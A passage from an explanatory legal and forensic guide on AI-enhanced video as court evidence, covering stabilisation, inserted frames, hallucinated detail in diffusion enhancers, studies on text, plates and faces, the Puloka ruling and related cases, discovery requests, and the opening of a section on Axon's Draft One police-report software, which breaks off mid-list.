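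2. It adds these movements together into a path for the camera and smooths the path, for example by averaging each position with its neighbours. If the camera's sideways positions in five frames are 0, 10, −4, 12 and 2 pixels, the average is 4, and the program has to correct the middle frame by 8 pixels.
3. It warps every frame to fit the smooth path. Few corrections are a whole number of pixels, so the program also has to interpolate, usually with a bilinear or bicubic formula.
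4. It crops the picture, because each shifted frame leaves an empty strip on one side.

Stabilising shifts each frame to counter camera shake, and cropping out the blank edges this leaves can remove evidence. If the largest sideways correction in a 1,920 by 1,080 video is 60 pixels, the program cuts 60 pixels from each side and about 34 from the top and bottom to keep the shape. This removes some 12 per cent of the picture, which could include a second officer standing at the edge. Some programs instead fill the blank edges with pixels from neighbouring frames or with AI-generated scenery, which is worse, because viewers then see things the camera did not record at that moment. An analyst can avoid both problems by placing the frames on a larger black canvas and letting them move within it.

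Stabilisation can also change how fast things seem to move. Suppose a man runs to the right at 6 pixels a frame while the person filming follows him at 4. He crosses the screen at 2 pixels a frame in the original, but at 6 once the software holds the background still. Neither version is false, but a juror who sees only the stabilised one may get a different idea of his speed. Stabilisation can also make a moving object look still. If a large moving object, such as a bus, supplies most of the points the software matches between frames, the software treats the bus's motion as the camera's and removes it, so the bus appears to stand still while the street slides past.

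Stabilisation can also distort the apparent movement of people close to the camera. If the bystander's phone moves five centimetres sideways, Reed, at 20 metres, shifts by about 0.03 degrees against a wall at 25 metres, which is less than one pixel in the video. If a chest camera moves the same distance, a suspect half a metre away shifts by about five degrees against a wall at five metres. A program that holds the wall steady leaves that shift in the picture, and a viewer will tend to see it as the suspect lunging.

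In Ames's case the shake is itself evidence, because a punch to the shoulder should jolt a camera on the chest. Stabilising her footage would remove much of the jolt, so the expert should receive the unstabilised version.

Repeating a stabilisation usually requires the same program, version and settings. Vendors of commercial products rarely publish their full method, and some products choose matching points partly at random, so results may differ slightly between runs. Many phones also stabilise footage while recording, so the original recording already includes cropping and warping that nobody can undo.

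### Inserted frames

A camera recording at 30 frames a second captures a frame every 33 milliseconds. Software can double the rate to 60 by inserting a new frame between each recorded pair, so half of the frames are synthetic. For smooth playback at quarter speed, it must generate three of every four frames.

The simplest programs for adding a frame between two others blend the two, which gives a moving hand a ghostly double. Better ones estimate how each patch of the picture moved and draw it halfway along its path, and newer ones use trained models. All of them have to assume something about what happened between the original frames, usually that things moved smoothly.

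Suppose Reed's hand is eight centimetres from Ames's shoulder in two consecutive frames. It may have stayed there, but at five metres a second it also had time to make the 16-centimetre trip to her shoulder and back, which takes 32 milliseconds. A frame inserted between them would show the hand hovering in mid-air, and the defence could present a blow as a near miss. If the hand had approached from one side and passed behind her, the same technique could show contact that never happened.

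Inserted frames do the most harm when lawyers argue over milliseconds, such as whether an officer fired before or after a man dropped a knife. At 30 frames per second, an event first visible in one frame happened at some point in the previous 33 milliseconds. If the knife leaves the man's hand in one frame and the muzzle flash appears in the next, the two events were anywhere from almost 0 to 67 milliseconds apart. Doubling the frame rate by inserting frames doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because the camera took no more pictures, even though the uncertainty appears to be halved. Slow motion makes actions look more deliberate, according to the research that the Visual Evidence Lab reviewed, and inserted frames remove the jerkiness that would remind viewers of the gaps.

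Timing errors can arise even when no one deliberately inserts frames. Phones often record frames at uneven intervals, and a program that converts the video to a constant frame rate will repeat some frames and drop others. SWGDE's separate guidance on frame timing, issued in 2019 and updated in 2022, covers the family of file formats that includes MP4. These formats store a time for every frame, so an analyst should read the times from the original recording and never count frames in a converted copy.

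### AI enhancement

Developers train an AI enhancer on a large collection of sharp pictures. They make blurred, shrunken or noisy copies and adjust a network until its output from each copy resembles the sharp version. The network learns general patterns, such as how knuckles, letters and eyelids usually look. Many recent enhancers are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, using the poor picture as a guide.

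Because the start is random, two runs on the same frame can differ. Fixing the starting number, called the seed, can make a run repeatable, but the detail it adds is still invented. With cloud products, the company may also replace the model between runs. SWGDE urges caution with such methods because analysts may struggle to identify what the software did and to repeat it accurately.

The added material can make up most of what viewers see. In *State v. Puloka*, the state's analyst testified that the AI tool had multiplied the number of pixels by about sixteen, according to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*. Bicubic enlargement could add as many, so the increase alone proves little. With bicubic resizing, however, anyone can calculate each new value from sixteen recorded pixels, whereas an AI enhancer's values depend on the pictures of other people and places it was trained on.

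A lawyer who receives footage with no log or manifest can look for visible signs of AI processing. Resch lists waxy skin, tattoos or lettering that change shape between frames, fingers that split or fuse, and clear white teeth in a mouth that was blurred. Footage with none of these signs may still have been lightly processed.

### The cost of a realistic picture

Better training will not remove the problem. Suppose a blurred patch is equally likely to be a dark pen stroke, with a brightness of 0, or blank paper, with a brightness of 200. A program that outputs the average, 100, is always wrong by 100, so its squared error is always 10,000. It produces a grey smudge, which no real page would contain.

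A second program has to produce pictures that look real, so it chooses 0 or 200 at random. Half the time it is right, and half the time it is wrong by 200, which gives a squared error of 40,000. Its average squared error is therefore 20,000, twice that of the smudge, and its mistakes look as convincing as its correct guesses.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a general result of this kind. They measured uncertainty by entropy power, which is, roughly, the variance of a bell-curve error that is equally unpredictable. Let N be the uncertainty that remains about the true picture once someone has the damaged one. Let P measure how far a program's outputs depart from the range of true pictures that could lie behind the damaged one, with 0 meaning perfect realism. The smallest uncertainty U(P) that any program can achieve then satisfies

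U(P) ≥ η(P) × N

where η(P) is close to 1 when realism is poor, rises as realism improves and equals 2 when P is 0. Perfect realism therefore costs at least twice the unavoidable uncertainty, whatever the model or its training data.

Bell-curve values give exactly the same errors as the pen stroke. If the true brightness varied around 100 with a variance of 10,000, answering 100 would again give a mean squared error of 10,000, and a random realistic draw would give 20,000. The theorem deals with continuous values, so the two-valued stroke only illustrates it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the average squared error per pixel of an unbiased program cannot fall below its uncertainty, so the minimum error rises with realism too. An earlier theorem they cite shows that perfect realism need not increase the error by more than a factor of two, or 3 decibels on a standard scale.

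Their experiments are consistent with this. They ran a range of enlargement programs on photographs shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, and none combined high realism with low uncertainty. Among the best programs, slightly more realistic pictures came with much greater uncertainty. The experiments used an upper estimate of uncertainty, because the entropy of a whole image is hard to calculate.

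Instead of choosing at random, a program could always show the most likely answer. Suppose a stroke is missing nine times in ten, with 0 standing for blank paper and 200 for a stroke. Always answering 0 gives an average squared error of 4,000, close to the 3,600 of the best possible answer, which is 20, but it erases every stroke that was there. Showing the most likely answer helps where general knowledge is reliable, as with a number plate whose format fixes which positions hold letters. But a court is often trying to establish whether something unusual happened, and a model that fills gaps with the usual will be least reliable on that point.

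Only more information about the scene, such as another frame, a closer camera or a less compressed copy, lowers N. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a calculation for individual pictures, based on the set of all realistic images that could have produced a given recording. If those images are nearly identical, a program that stays consistent with the recording cannot invent anything large. If they include both an open hand and a fist, any program could make a serious mistake. The paper also proves that programs which give stable or tightly grouped answers inevitably transfer some small false details.

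Their method measures the spread of the possible images without access to the true one, and they tested it on handwritten digits, satellite pictures and medical scans. To apply it to the bystander's video, an analyst would need an accurate model of how her phone blurred and compressed the scene, and a fair collection of possible scenes. Phone makers seldom publish such models, and the two sides would argue about which scenes to include.

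Visual inspection is an unreliable way to find detail that AI processing has invented. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which AI processing gave good or fair quality in 94.5 per cent of the accelerated sequences but introduced new artefacts in 84.8 per cent of them. Automatic detection is also difficult. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a circular problem in which researchers need labelled examples of invented detail to build a detector, but experts disagree about which details are invented.

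### Tests on text, number plates and faces

Text makes a good test because a letter is either right or wrong. In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 847 pairs of photographs of real scenes, one poor and one sharp in each pair, and had software read the words after each kind of processing. The table gives the share of the software's readings that were correct and the share of all words present that it read correctly.

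| Processing | Readings that were correct | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic resizing | 68.8% | 22.1% |
| PASD (AI) | 59.8% | 39.9% |
| TeReDiff (AI) | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| SUPIR (AI) | 44.9% | 36.6% |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 70.9% | 42.2% |

AI enhancement made many more words readable, but readable words were less likely to be correct. That trade-off might suit an investigator who wants leads and can check them, but it is a bad one for a jury, which sees one clear word and no alternatives. On the smallest text, only 15 per cent of the readings from TeReDiff were correct. *GLYPH-SR* (2025) gives a likely cause: common training methods reward a similar appearance and treat letters as texture, so they penalise a sharp but wrong letter only slightly.

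The last row of the table shows that limiting the enhancement helps. TGSR looks for text that the enhancer is probably inventing and moves those areas back towards a plainer enlargement, so they stay blurred. This is far from a complete fix. On images from one enhancer that was not in the training data, TGSR's detector caught only about a quarter of the false text.

AI enhancement tools can score much lower on real footage than on artificially degraded images. Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, filmed vehicles on a Brazilian road and compared distant and close shots of the same number plates. Software read every character correctly on 2.2 per cent of the distant plates and 85.2 per cent of the close ones. After AI enhancement of a single distant image, it read between 18.4 and 29.9 per cent of plates correctly,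 depending on the tool. Combining five enhanced images raised the best result to 42.3 per cent. One tool that scored 19.6 per cent on this footage had scored 93.9 per cent in earlier tests on artificially degraded plates.

A later contest suggests that enhancement may not be the important part. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes how 99 teams read 3,000 plates from five poor images each. The winners trained an enhancer and a reader together and got 82.13 per cent of the plates completely right. The third-placed team skipped enhancement, read each poor image directly and combined the readings by voting, which gave 80.17 per cent. The strongest entries all made good use of the five frames.

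The contest also tested the programs' confidence scores. On average, the winning program was only 6.67 percentage points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and the third-placed program was only 2.38 points more confident. A court may therefore learn very little from an analyst who reports "95 per cent confidence" from such software.

Results for faces conflict. A 2025 study by the University of Bradford and Dubai Police, *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues), reported that enhancement raised correct matches from 29.1 to 84.5 per cent. The team used clean photographs that they had damaged artificially, the practice that inflated the number-plate tool's results. The 84.5 per cent is also an average that includes undamaged photographs, all of which matched. Although the study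 reports 24,000 attempts, every percentage in its breakdown by type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests about 21 test pictures for each type. The large gains on blurred faces may be real, but they need to be repeated on genuine surveillance footage.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built line-ups from a collection of 491,414 photographs. Each line-up contained another picture of the target and pictures of five lookalikes. A recognition program found the target in 89.5 per cent of line-ups. When the researchers used AI to turn every line-up face towards the camera and restore its detail, success fell to 77.8 per cent. When they processed only the line-ups that another program predicted would fail, it rose to 92.8 per cent. Selection was essential because the same treatment spoiled 60 per cent of the line-ups that the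 recognition program had originally got right.

Processing can make a picture look better while making the person in it harder to identify. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same point about standard image-quality scores, which can rise as a face becomes less like the real person's.

Filling in a covered face is the extreme case, because the recording holds no information about the hidden part. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, internet users had the chatbot Grok remove the mask from a picture, and many wrongly identified the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) later tested the technique on photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks. With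 a face-matching program set to wrongly match one in 100 pairs of different people, 8.1 per cent of the reconstructed faces failed to match the real senator. At a stricter setting of one in a million, 52.3 per cent failed. Pairs of ordinary photographs of the same person almost never failed at either setting.

The researchers also had ChatGPT reconstruct one senator's face 100 times. The similarity scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, compared with averages of 0.71 for two real photographs of one person and 0.04 for photographs of different people. Senators' faces may appear in the models' training data, so results for an unknown suspect could be worse.

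### Processing footage for court

An analyst who expects a challenge in court can work as follows:

1. Start with the mildest operation that could answer the question. For Reed's hand, that means cropping, brightening and enlarging with nearest-neighbour. If the hand is still unclear, the analyst should report that the video does not show whether it was a fist.
2. Log the order of the steps and the frames used, as well as the program, version and settings. Order matters, as sharpening before enlarging gives different pixels from sharpening afterwards. For a trained model, the record should also include the model's version and the seed.
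3. Show the result beside the original, at the same size and the same moment. SWGDE advises practitioners to bring both versions to court, to prepare enlargements in advance and to check how the courtroom's screens will resize them.
4. Test the whole process on footage with known content.

In its guidance on image analysis, SWGDE counts enhancement as part of the forensic examination and expects examiners to document and report it. Its November 2025 document on admissibility adds that examiners need enough training in image science to support their opinions. A film editor may produce a better-looking picture without being able to explain where its details came from.

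For the fourth step, Lind, the analyst in Reed's case, could take the same model of phone to the same street at night and film a colleague from 20 metres, with an open hand in 20 clips and a fist in another 20. She would process the clips exactly as she had processed the evidence, and someone who did not know the answers would classify each hand. If they classified several open hands as fists, the prosecutor should not use the enhanced clip. Even if they made no errors on the 20 open-hand clips, the true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

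Two quicker checks can reveal errors in an enhanced frame but cannot show that it is accurate. Lind could shrink the frame back to its original size and compare it with the recording. A clear mismatch would mean the tool had changed what the camera recorded, but a match would prove little, because grey cloth and stripes both shrink to a value of 100. She could also run the tool many times with different seeds. If the hand is a fist in some versions and open in others, the recording is not enough to determine its position. Even if it is always a fist, that may only be because the model learned from pictures in which struggling people clench their hands.

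Forensic guidance on trained models lags behind the tools. In August 2026, SWGDE's *Current Documents* list still included a January 2021 overview of AI in video analysis, which predates today's diffusion-based enhancers. The 2022 guidance on resizing has one cautious paragraph on trained models, which sets no test that a tool must pass and no acceptable error rate.

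## How courts have ruled on AI-enhanced video

No forensic body has set a test that an AI enhancer must pass, so individual judges have to decide whether a jury may watch its output. Few have faced the question. In the leading ruling, *State v. Puloka*, issued on 29 March 2024, a trial judge in King County, Washington, refused to admit an AI-enhanced phone video offered by the defendant.

### Ten seconds outside a sports bar

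On 26 September 2021, Joshua Puloka got into a fight at a sports bar in Des Moines, a city south of Seattle, and fired into a crowded car park, killing Ezra Taylor, Antoine Matthews and Angelia Hylton. According to Quimbee's case summary of *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm the quarrel, then fired in self-defence and killed the three by accident.

A bystander filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the clip on Snapchat, which probably compressed it further. The court admitted the unaltered clip, but it was small, blurred and blocky. The defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, to make it clearer. He used Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that enlarges and sharpens video with trained models, and then the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports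 bar*, he enhanced seven videos in all, and the defence planned to show at least this one.

The prosecution objected, and Judge Leroy McCullough heard from an expert on each side. Racherbaeumer had worked with video since 1993 but said he had no forensic training. He testified that Topaz added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. According to another summary, Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka*, he did not know what videos the company had trained its models on, whether the models used generative AI, or whether forensic analysts used the program. He agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

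The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who said that about half of his 300 court appearances over ten years had been for the defence. He testified that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels by about sixteen, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. The enhancement had changed the shape and colour of objects in the clip. The program had also removed compression artefacts, so an analyst could no longer tell which frames the phone had stored as complete pictures and which it had built from neighbouring frames. In footage of a shooting, the difference can affect where a hand seems to be.

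Fredericks contrasted Topaz with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, which forensic analysts have used for decades and can reproduce in several programs. One program he named was Premiere Pro, which Racherbaeumer had also used, so his objection was to Topaz, not to editing software in general.

### The ruling

Washington uses the *Frye* test, and McCullough held that AI enhancement of trial video was a novel technique, so the defence, as proponent, had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. The defence relied on people who produce video professionally, but McCullough decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not peer-reviewed the Topaz method, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it. According to *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg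 Traurig, he also noted that the defence had offered no appellate decision or article approving such evidence.

McCullough excluded the clip on two further grounds. It failed Washington's version of Rule 702 because the method was not reliable enough to help the jury, and it failed the state's Rule 403 because the danger of prejudice and confusion substantially outweighed any value it had as proof. Resch quotes the judge's finding that the clip used opaque methods to represent "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports that McCullough also feared "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and a long side-trial about how the model worked.

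A witness who watches an AI-enhanced video of a scene she saw in the dark may later describe the video instead of what she originally saw, and neither she nor the lawyer questioning her will be able to tell the difference.

Both sides used the original clip at trial, and the defence's other expert, Matt Nodel, could base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka of all eight counts on 2 May 2024, according to Kent Reporter's *King County jury convicts man in 2021 Des Moines triple murder*. He received life without parole because this was his third strike, according to KING 5's *Man who killed 3 people outside Des Moines sports bar sentenced*. No appellate court has reversed the ruling on the video, according to Resch. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so other judges will follow *Puloka* only if they find it convincing.

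### What was wrong with the added pixels

Resch suggests making the expert admit in cross-examination that about fifteen of every sixteen pixels have no recorded counterpart. Bicubic resizing to the same size adds just as many, so a judge who excluded Puloka's video because of the pixel count would also have to exclude every ordinary enlargement of that size, including those that Fredericks recommended.

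The better objection to AI enhancement is that an opponent cannot trace the added detail back to the recording, although they can do so after bicubic resizing. Fredericks's evidence about altered shapes directly supports this objection, and either side could have checked that evidence by laying the enhanced frames over the originals.

His point about the lost frame structure is weaker because it applies to almost any processed clip. Brightening a video in Premiere Pro and exporting it also re-encodes it, which replaces the phone's pattern of complete and copied frames with a new one. An analyst who needs the old pattern can go back to the original file.

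The models' opacity also seems less important than McCullough made it in his ruling. Greenberg Traurig expects courts to keep excluding enhanced video unless they learn more about what goes into the models. But even with a complete list of Topaz's training videos, McCullough could not have known whether a particular edge came from the bystander's phone. Test results from footage with known content, filmed in similar conditions, would have helped him much more, and the defence had none.

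Reproducibility could mislead a court in the same way, since a program with a fixed seed would invent the same fist every time.

### Whose acceptance counts

The choice of relevant community largely decided the case. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that Topaz's wide use in cinematography did not persuade the judge. If the relevant community had included video producers, the defence might well have satisfied *Frye*.

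McCullough's choice of forensic video analysts over video producers was sound, because producers mostly judge whether a picture looks good, while a court needs to know whether it is accurate. A defendant could fairly object that forensic video analysis has close ties to the police, whose agencies are well represented in SWGDE, the working group whose guidance Fredericks cited. Letting that community decide which methods are acceptable could favour prosecutors over time. But researchers who study image restoration probably wouldn't have supported Puloka's exhibit either. Cohen and colleagues, who belong to that group, proved that making output more realistic increases its uncertainty.

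Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the ruling but expected that courts might eventually accept similar technology. General acceptance among forensic analysts could come one task at a time. They might accept a trained program that reads number plates from several frames and has a published error rate, but still reject one that redraws hands.

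Wider acceptance of today's realistic enhancers would satisfy *Frye*, but it would not restore detail missing from the recording, and McCullough's findings on reliability and confusion would still apply.

Federal courts and the states that follow *Daubert* treat general acceptance as only one factor, so the argument there would turn sooner to testing and error rates. A filmmaker could not avoid the inquiry by describing enhancement as a craft, because the US Supreme Court extended it to technical and experience-based testimony in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Relating to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) covers the decision.

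### When the defendant offers the clip

The court in *Puloka* excluded AI-enhanced video offered by the defendant, although the case is often cited as protecting defendants. In Washington, once a defendant raises self-defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Puloka needed only to create a reasonable doubt, so his lawyers could have argued that the jury should see a plausible version of events even if nobody could prove it accurate.

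The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar conflicts between reliability rules and the right to present a defence. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), it struck down a blanket ban on testimony refreshed by hypnosis, because the ban prevented a defendant from giving her own account of a shooting. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), it upheld a ban on lie-detector evidence that a defendant in a military court wanted to use.

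Puloka's position was closer to Scheffer's, because he still had the original video, an expert who could discuss it and the right to testify. The expert could have made the argument honestly by telling jurors which possibilities the blurred clip did not rule out. A sharpened clip would have shown them one of those possibilities as if the phone had recorded it.

Prosecutors in Washington face the same test. *State v. Sipin* (Kennedy, 2005), an appeal judge's opinion, describes a *Frye* hearing the state had to go through over crash-simulation software it wanted to use to prove who had been driving a car. Courts could in principle apply a looser rule to defendants alone, since only defendants have a constitutional right to present a defence. But the danger of misleading the jury would be the same, and prosecutors could not appeal a resulting acquittal.

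### Rulings on zooming and lightening

As of December 2025, Resch had found no published US decision approving generative enhancement as trial evidence, and no court since then appears to have admitted it over a challenge like the one in *Puloka*. This is weak evidence of a consensus, because trial judges often rule without publishing anything and plea bargains usually end cases before anyone contests an exhibit. The Visual Evidence Lab reports that US courts still have no clear and consistent guidelines on presenting video. The most prominent later ruling on AI video, in which an Arizona court threw out a sentence, concerned a generated likeness of a dead man rather than a processed recording (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*).

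Courts have accepted conventional processing much more readily. In *People v. Jackson* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, prosecutors had magnified surveillance videos of a drive-by killing that showed a heavyset man in a fedora-style cap firing a rifle from the back seat. Jackson argued that admitting the enhanced versions mid-trial violated his constitutional rights. The court rejected the claim and affirmed his sentence of life without parole.

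The processing can be informal. In *People v. Acevedo* (2025), a detective investigating a murder outside a grocery store watched dark, grainy footage of a shirtless gunman frame by frame. He photographed the frames, then enlarged and lightened the photographs on his mobile phone. At trial, he testified that blurry dark shapes on the man's body matched the positions and shades of Acevedo's tattoos, although he could not make out what the shapes depicted. The California Court of Appeal held that his testimony helped the jury notice subtle details, and that jurors could compare the pictures for themselves.

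Acevedo's lawyers challenged the detective's opinion but not his method, so nobody asked how the phone had processed the image. Many phones reduce noise with trained models, so photographing a screen with one could introduce AI into what everyone in court would call zooming in. The tattoos may well have been real, since witnesses knew the gunman by Acevedo's nickname. But the prosecution could have avoided the question of AI processing by having an analyst enlarge the original file with a documented formula. Both California opinions are unpublished, so lawyers there generally cannot cite them as authority.

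Older rulings on editing software also favoured admission. eDiscovery Law's *People v. Saibu* summarises a 2011 California appeal over still pictures that an expert had enhanced in Photoshop. The court saw no need for a *Kelly* hearing, California's equivalent of a *Frye* hearing, and doubted that Photoshop counted as a scientific technique. It noted that the expert had used Photoshop for eight years and that a Washington appeal court had accepted it for enhancing fingerprints. Witnesses also confirmed that the video showed the events they had seen.

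That reasoning is now outdated, because Photoshop includes generative tools that can add objects the camera never recorded. A court that approved Photoshop by name in 2011 approved a quite different program from today's. Judges should ask which operation the analyst used, regardless of the program.

Nebraska's Supreme Court also upheld the admission of disputed video in a murder case, *State v. Lorello*, as summarised by Justia. The defendant objected to "manipulated" surveillance video from several sources, which prosecutors used to compare the way people in it walked with the way he walked in another video.

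Courts are less consistent about who may interpret footage. In January 2025, a federal judge in Tacoma let forensic video experts testify about body-camera footage of a fatal police shooting but barred them from giving opinions on what it did or did not show, according to *Judge Admits Video Expert, Police Practices Experts In Fatal Shooting Case* (Mealey's, 2025). An AI-enhanced clip could get around such a limit. If a model draws a gun where the recording has a dark smudge, the picture gives the jury an opinion about what the footage shows, and the lawyers cannot cross-examine the model.

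### Objections to an enhanced exhibit

In the invented case of Daniel Reed, the prosecutor might offer an enhanced version of the bystander's video in which Reed's hand is clearly a fist. Reed's lawyer might first object under Rule 1002, the best evidence rule, which requires a party to produce the original recording to prove what it contains. Resch warns that this objection fails once the prosecutor produces the file from the phone.

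A more precise objection is that the clip is not a duplicate. Under Rule 1003, a party can use a duplicate in place of the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the substitution would be unfair. Rule 1001(e) defines a duplicate as a counterpart that "accurately reproduces the original". Resch argues that a clip full of synthesised detail is a reconstruction made by an expert and does not meet this definition.

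The argument depends on what "accurately" means. Brightening a video changes almost every pixel, so requiring identical pixel values would disqualify many exhibits. A more workable rule would let a duplicate change how recorded information looks but not add to it. A nearest-neighbour enlargement would pass, because shrinking it again gives back the original exactly. The enhanced clip in *Puloka* would fail because the enhancement altered shapes. Sharpening is a harder case because it adds halos that were not in the recording, although a fixed formula derives them from it.

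If the defense won this point, the prosecutor could still seek to admit the clip, but would have to justify it as expert evidence or as a visual aid.

A party challenging a video also needs evidence about that particular video. In *State v. Amyda*, the deepfake case, the defendant argued that the video was a copy of doubtful authenticity because AI can now produce convincing fakes. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the Iowa Supreme Court affirmed the conviction, partly because the defence offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. Reed's lawyer is better placed because the prosecution admits using software. A few pairs of matching original and enhanced frames in which the enhancer changed an outline would help Reed's defence more than general articles about AI.

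If the prosecutor offers the clip as expert evidence, Rule 702 applies, and Reed's lawyer can object that nobody has validated the method. Resch points out that no public forensic study shows how often consumer enhancers misrepresent clothing, hand positions or weapons. If the prosecutor responds with the vendor's benchmark scores, Reed's lawyer could cite the number-plate tool whose score fell sharply when researchers tested it on real footage instead of artificially degraded images.

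The prosecutor might instead call the clip a visual aid. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that courts should treat AI output this way, like an animated reconstruction of an accident. Since December 2024, Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has governed such aids in federal court. These aids are not evidence and normally stay out of the jury room. The judge weighs how much they help the jury against the danger that they will mislead it.

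Jurors are more likely to forget that they are watching someone's reconstruction when they see a sharpened clip than when they see an animation, because the clip looks like the recording itself. Even obvious reconstructions need a factual basis. Before the 2019 trial of Mohamed Noor, a Minneapolis police officer charged with murder, prosecutors wanted to show videos built from a laser scan of the scene. The court was less concerned about the scanning technology than about the factual foundation for parts of the videos and whether they would help the jury (Minnesota District Court, 2019). The judge let prosecutors use the scan's measurements to label maps and other images. Reed's judge could similarly let the analyst mark the position of the hand on an unprocessed frame.

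Under the "silent witness" theory, courts can admit a recording that nobody can vouch for from memory if the party offering it proves that the recording process was reliable. A phone camera usually meets this standard. Resch raises the further objection that an enhanced clip cannot rest on the phone's reliability, because most of what viewers see came from a different process. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the enhancer was reliable, and the validation needed to do so is missing.

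### What to ask for before trial

These objections depend on knowing what the analyst did, which an exported clip does not show. Resch recommends asking for the items below. He notes that in *Puloka*, Racherbaeumer could not produce any logs, project files or settings.

| Request | What an expert can do with it |
|---|---|
| Original file in its native format, with metadata | Check the hash and compare frames with the enhanced clip |
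| Program, exact version and all settings | Repeat the processing |
| Project files, presets and activity logs | Find steps missing from the analyst's account |
| Every other version produced, and the reason for choosing this one | See whether the disputed detail was stable |
| Validation tests and error rates | Judge whether they used comparable footage |
| Results from conventional resizing | See whether the detail appears without AI |
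| Information about training data | Look for groups or scenes that the data neglected |

Vendors are unlikely to disclose much about their training data. The discarded versions of a clip are easier to obtain and probably more revealing. If an enhancer draws a fist in one run out of four and an open hand in the others, an analyst who runs it eight times has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one fist, and may sincerely think that version is the clearest. A jury that sees only the chosen clip cannot know about the others.

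Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, and a version of the video showing an open hand would clearly favour Reed. In federal cases, Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also entitles the defence to a statement of an expert's opinions and the reasons for them. Courts may forgive late disclosure, as the court did in *Saibu*, where the defence had a chance to find its own expert. Reed's lawyer should therefore make the request early enough for an expert to rerun the software.

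If the police have overwritten the original, Resch suggests asking the judge to exclude the enhanced clip or impose another sanction. The constitutional argument is harder to win than he implies. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. The practical argument is stronger, because without the original the prosecutor cannot show that the enhancer did not alter the hand.

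Lawyers should also ask about enhanced images that never became exhibits. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of an investigator who uses an AI tool to make a smeared number plate readable, traces the owner and then builds a conventional case. The police report may say only that officers identified the suspect after reviewing surveillance footage. *Puloka* does not protect the defendant, because the jury never sees the enhanced plate. In the Brazilian road tests, most readings from a single enhanced image were wrong, so an investigator who relies on such a reading will often be looking for the wrong car. To find out about the enhancement, a defence lawyer has to ask whether anyone used AI on the footage at any stage, and request the same files and settings as for an exhibit.

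## How software drafts a police report from body-camera audio

If Officer Ames's department uses Draft One, which Axon launched in April 2024, speech recognition software transcribes her body-camera audio of Reed's arrest, a language model drafts a report from the transcript, and she edits the draft before signing it. An error can enter at any of these steps, and a reader can't tell from the finished report which step introduced it.

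### From the camera to the records system

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes the process. When Ames stops recording, her camera sends the audio to Axon Evidence, the company's online storage service for footage, which transcribes it automatically. Five minutes after the recording ends, she can ask for a draft. She could have one before midnight, hours before she docks the camera and uploads the video.

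The officer picks one or more recordings, which need not come from an Axon camera. The software labels recordings with poor sound as not recommended. The officer then enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a draft length of about 200, 300 to 500, or 600 to 800 words.

Her answers determine whether she can continue. By default, Axon's Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for any incident that ended in an arrest, so Ames could not use it for Reed unless her department had changed the settings. An officer who is blocked can go back, change the answers and try again. The audit trail, a log of each user's actions, records both attempts, but a supervisor has to check it to notice.

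On the next screen, the software lists details that seem to be missing from the transcript. Ames can type or dictate answers and add her own notes, which the model works into the narrative. Axon does not store this text, and the audit trail shows only that she supplied some. If the first draft says Reed threw a punch and the recording does not support that, nobody can later tell from Axon's records whether Ames put it in her notes or the model made it up.

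The model receives the transcript, the notes and a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions written by the vendor. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist interviewed in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), calls these prompts part of each vendor's "secret sauce". The model writes in the first person by default, so its text already reads as Ames's own account.

Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model leaves a gap in square brackets beginning with the word INSERT. One might ask Ames to describe how Reed resisted. She has to replace every gap before she can submit the report. Departments can switch on two further checks:

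- The software plants absurd sentences in the draft, such as one about a spy network made up of trained squirrels, and the officer must delete them.
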